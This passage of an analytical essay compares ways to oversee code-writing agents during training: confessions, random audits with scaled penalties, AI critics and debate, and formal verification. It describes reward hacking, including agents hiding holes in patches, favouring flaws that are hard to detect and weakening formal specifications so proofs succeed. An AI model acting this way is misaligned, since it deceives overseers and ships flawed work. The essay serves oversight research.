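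The trainer therefore rewards the agent only once for each trick, which does little harm if the flawed patch never leaves the training environment. But the explanation has to help with a whole class of outputs. An explanation of how the agent hides holes in its patches might expose hundreds of them, while one that only points out a hole in line 40 exposes a single patch. Saunders names two further difficulties. Each kind of explanation is rewarded only once, so the agent gets little to learn from, and it may be able to carry out a trick long before it can explain it well enough. Until then, the overseer has no way to notice the problem.

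OpenAI more recently proposed giving the explanation a separate reward. After finishing a task, the model enters a *confession* phase in which it must report any cheating, and an honest report earns the reward even if the model cheated. In a 2026 blog post on reward hacking, Beren proposes also requiring the model to name something checkable, such as the test it altered and the line number. The model would then give the probability that a second checker will uphold the confession and the probability that the ordinary grader noticed the same cheat. It would be penalized by the squared error of each probability, so its best strategy would be to report its actual estimates. A confession would be especially useful to the trainer when the model gives a low probability that the grader noticed the cheat.

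Beren's design still lowers the task reward when the confession and the grader report the same cheat. That brings back the conflict unless training applies each reward only to the part of the output that earned it. Beren has not tested the design, which also can't reveal a flaw the policy hasn't detected.

### Random audits with scaled penalties

An expert who can find most flaws may be too expensive to use on every patch. If an audit costs 5 points, auditing every patch costs more than ten times what a perfect check is worth at p = 5%. Auditing one patch in fifty costs an average of 0.1 points per patch.

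Saunders proposes making up for the rarity of detection with a penalty inversely proportional to its probability, an idea he traces to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's 1789 work on punishment. Suppose a flawed patch earns 1 if nobody catches it and −X if an audit does, which happens with probability q. It earns less on average than the fallback if

(1 − q) · 1 − q · X < 0.3.

At q = 2%, the penalty X has to be above 34. In the library example, reading ten random books out of a million would catch a copy from a single source once in 100,000 attempts, so X would have to be about 70,000.

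A penalty of 34 deters only a policy that is sure of the flaw. If the policy thinks there is a 50% chance of one, submitting the patch earns 0.65 on average, although its true value is −4. To make the average reward equal the true value, the trainer has to divide the full 10-point loss from a flaw by the chance of detection:

| Chance of catching a flaw | Penalty that deters known flaws | Penalty that matches true value |
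|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4 | 19 |
| 10% | 6 | 99 |
| 2% | 34 | 499 |
| 0.1% | 699 | 9,999 |

With the penalties in the last column, a policy that assigns probability u to a flaw in its output has an expected reward of 1 − 10u for that output. It should use the fallback when u is above 7%, which is what the trainer wants.

Saunders assumes an agent that correctly understands how the reward works. A policy in ordinary training has to learn this from samples, and at q = 2% it earns full reward for 49 of every 50 flawed patches. With a penalty of 499, the average reward for flawed patches is 9.3 points below the fallback, but single rewards have a standard deviation of 70. It takes roughly 230 flawed attempts before the difference reaches two standard errors. At q = 0.1%, with a penalty of 9,999, it takes about 4,600. In both cases, auditors will have caught about five flaws by then. If 5% of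 patches are flawed, a perfect auditor needs about 100 audits to catch five, however thinly the trainer spreads them. Auditing less often therefore delays learning without reducing the number of audits needed, and uncaught flaws keep earning full reward in the meantime.

GRPO makes this worse by dividing by the spread of the rewards. Suppose a group contains six sound patches, one flawed patch and one fallback. If no audit catches the flaw, the flawed patch has an advantage of +0.38 and the fallback −2.65. If an audit catches it, the flawed patch gets −2.65 whether the penalty is 34 or 499. At q = 2%, the averages are +0.32 for the flawed patch and −2.59 for the fallback, so training strongly favours the flawed patch over the fallback. Audits would have to catch about half of all flaws to reverse this preference. A trainer who uses scaled penalties therefore has to leave out the division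 and avoid any cap on rewards or updates that would reduce the penalty.

Large penalties can also make an agent too cautious. In Saunders's example, an agent must choose between analysing Shakespeare and analysing an obscure blog post. Far more books discuss Shakespeare, so an analysis of his work is more likely to resemble one of them by accident. To avoid the penalty, the agent picks the blog post even if an analysis of Shakespeare would be more valuable.

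The same thing happens with patches if some flaws are easier to catch than others. Suppose the penalty is 499, set for a detection rate of 2%. If the policy estimates a chance u that a patch has a kind of flaw that audits catch 20% of the time, its expected reward for submitting is 1 − 100u, so it gives up on the patch when u reaches 0.7%. If audits catch that kind of flaw only 0.2% of the time, it submits the patch unless u is above 70%. Training therefore pushes the policy towards flaws that are hard to detect, as Saunders warns. False alarms add to the problem, because if auditors audit 2% of patches and wrongly condemn 7% of the sound ones they audit, sound patches earn no more than the fallback on average.

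In theory, the trainer could set each penalty according to the policy's own estimate of the chance of detection, but Saunders says it is unrealistic to expect the trainer to know that estimate. Using a lower limit on the estimate would still deter known flaws and remove some of the overcaution. Beren gives audits a more modest role, as rare and expensive checks for cases where neither the grader nor the policy reports a problem. The same audits provide the estimate of p that every rule in the earlier sections needs.

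### AI critics and debate

An AI critic can check every patch for flaws, and it has no reason to hide them if the trainer rewards it for finding them. This helps because, as discussed with the Arbital cases, a policy has no reason to volunteer evidence against its own work. In a *debate*, one AI attacks an output, another defends it, and the grader decides who is right.

Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview as a critic of real code in Project Glasswing, its effort to find security flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's update on the project, the model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. People, mostly at six independent security firms, assessed 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were high or critical.

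A critic with that accuracy would seldom flag a sound patch. Replacing a flagged patch with the fallback would gain 9.3 points nine times out of ten and lose 0.7 points otherwise. The critic's value therefore depends almost entirely on what share of flawed patches it catches, which these figures don't measure. At p = 5%, a critic that catches half of the flawed patches is worth about 0.23 points per patch, and one that catches a tenth is worth less than 0.05.

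*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites a study of a related task, in which language models wrote formal descriptions of what a program should do. Many of the descriptions were wrong, and AI judges missed a quarter of the wrong ones. The last column of the table of check values uses the same miss rate, so such a judge would be worth using at p = 5% and nearly useless at 20%.

Running the critic may take less work than dealing with its reports. Only 28% of the serious reports from Mythos Preview had been carefully assessed at the time of the update. Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026) describes the same bottleneck. Many models can search for flaws in parallel, but people then have to confirm the reports, rank them and fix the code. A trainer can avoid much of this work by rewarding a critic only for reports that come with a test the patch fails, since a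 computer can run the test.

Flaws that don't crash anything are harder to demonstrate. A *logic bug* breaks an unwritten rule about how the software should behave, such as the rule that only an account's owner can close it, and rarely triggers automatic detectors. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find these bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. So it makes sense to try a plain AI reviewer before building a more elaborate system such as a debate.

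Beren suggests debate for disputes that a single judge cannot settle, again without testing the idea, and warns that a critic trained to find fault may push the policy to write defensive code that checks every trivial detail. In the extreme, the critic invents readings of the task that no patch can satisfy, and the policy stops earning any reward. To prevent this, Beren proposes letting the policy appeal and making the critic justify each test as a fair reading of the task. The policy and critic may also adapt to each other until both overlook the same part of the task, which is harder to notice.

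Debate also requires a short argument that exposes the fault. Suppose a policy defends a design with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and the grader has time to check ten. If the critic can point to the bad step, the grader only has to check that step. But if the critic only suspects that the conclusion is false, the grader has a 1% chance of finding the error by checking ten steps at random. A critic could raise the same suspicion about a sound argument of the same length. The grader can believe such critics and reject both the flawed design and the sound one, or ignore them and accept both, but it still cannot tell the two apart. The same problem arises with encrypted messages in pictures, because a critic without the key has no evidence to give the grader.

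### Proofs that a computer can check

*Formal verification* replaces the grader's judgement with a mathematical proof. Somebody writes a property, such as "this program never reads outside its own memory", in a formal language. The policy, rather than the grader, then has to find a proof that its code has the property, which may be very hard. A small program called a proof checker tests every step of the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that this suits language models well, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model can try again.

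Until recently, formal verification was too expensive for most software. The best-known success is seL4, an operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code. Tolmach and Klaus note that its specification alone took years of expert work.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) shows how much less effort formal verification now takes. With its partner Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The researchers started from *fuzz tests*, which feed a library many random inputs to see if it crashes. They turned 239 of these tests into statements that, for *any* input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or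 failed assertion. Random testing could never establish this, because there are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs.

The proofs are far too long for people to read, but nobody needs to, because the checker verifies them. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts them at about 180 million lines in total, and some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a security hole in libexpat, an XML-parsing library.

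A trainer could reward a patch fully only if it comes with such a proof, and give every other patch the reward for the fallback. This rejects sound patches that the policy can't prove. Suppose for the moment that the proof rules out every kind of flaw, and let k be the share of sound patches that the policy can prove. At p = 5%, the rule is worth

0.95k · 1 + (1 − 0.95k) · 0.3 = 0.3 + 0.665k,

which beats accepting everything only if k is above 30%. Policies may not reach that on code they have to write and prove from scratch. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, report an end-to-end success rate of 7.8% on 687 programming problems for their own system, built on the older model Claude Opus 4.7. Newer models probably do better, and a patch to a program that already has a proof may need only a small change to it.

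### What a proof leaves uncovered

The no-crash proofs cover only the chosen entry points and a simplified model of a computer, which runs one thread at a time on a RISC-V processor, a design much less common than the x86 chips in most servers. According to OpenNET, the model excludes errors from multithreading, from code that loads while the program runs and from misbehaving hardware. Some of these gaps are closing. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux, which Leip believes is the first published proof of its kind. Because the proof is about the compiled program, it holds even if the compiler has bugs.

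A larger gap is between the property proved and what people want. A patch that lets anyone log in without a password could still be proved never to crash. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, agrees that AI has made formal verification mainstream, but warns that people mean many different things by "formally verified".

The gap becomes dangerous if the policy writes the property itself. Tolmach and Klaus observe that an agent rewarded for a successful proof has an incentive to weaken the statement. In their example, an AI translator put a deliberately false claim into formal language, that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The translator declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. In another study they cite, the computer accepted 89.5% of an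 agent's formal statements, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

Vempaty and colleagues showed that a successful verification can mean little. They reproduced an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On a set of simple programming problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones made no formal claim about what the result should be. For those programs, the verifier had confirmed other properties, such as that the program would finish. The prompt had not asked for claims about the result, so the model was not cheating by leaving them out.

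An output can satisfy its stated claim and still be wrong if the claim is weak. In an example from Vempaty and colleagues, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification accepts any result of zero or more, so a program that always returns 0 passes. Their system requires every program to refer to a separate specification, yet 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. If each failure did as much harm as a flawed patch, accepting these programs would be worse than using the fallback.

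The trainer should therefore write the property, or at least have it reviewed by someone other than the policy. That takes expert time, but one property can be used for many patches. Suppose writing and reviewing a no-crash property takes effort equivalent to 50 points, the proofs add almost nothing to that, and the property rules out a third of all flaws. At p = 5%, it is worth up to 0.155 points per patch, so it makes up for the 50 points after about 320 patches. A property that rules out every flaw would do so after only about 110, but for most software nobody knows how to write one.
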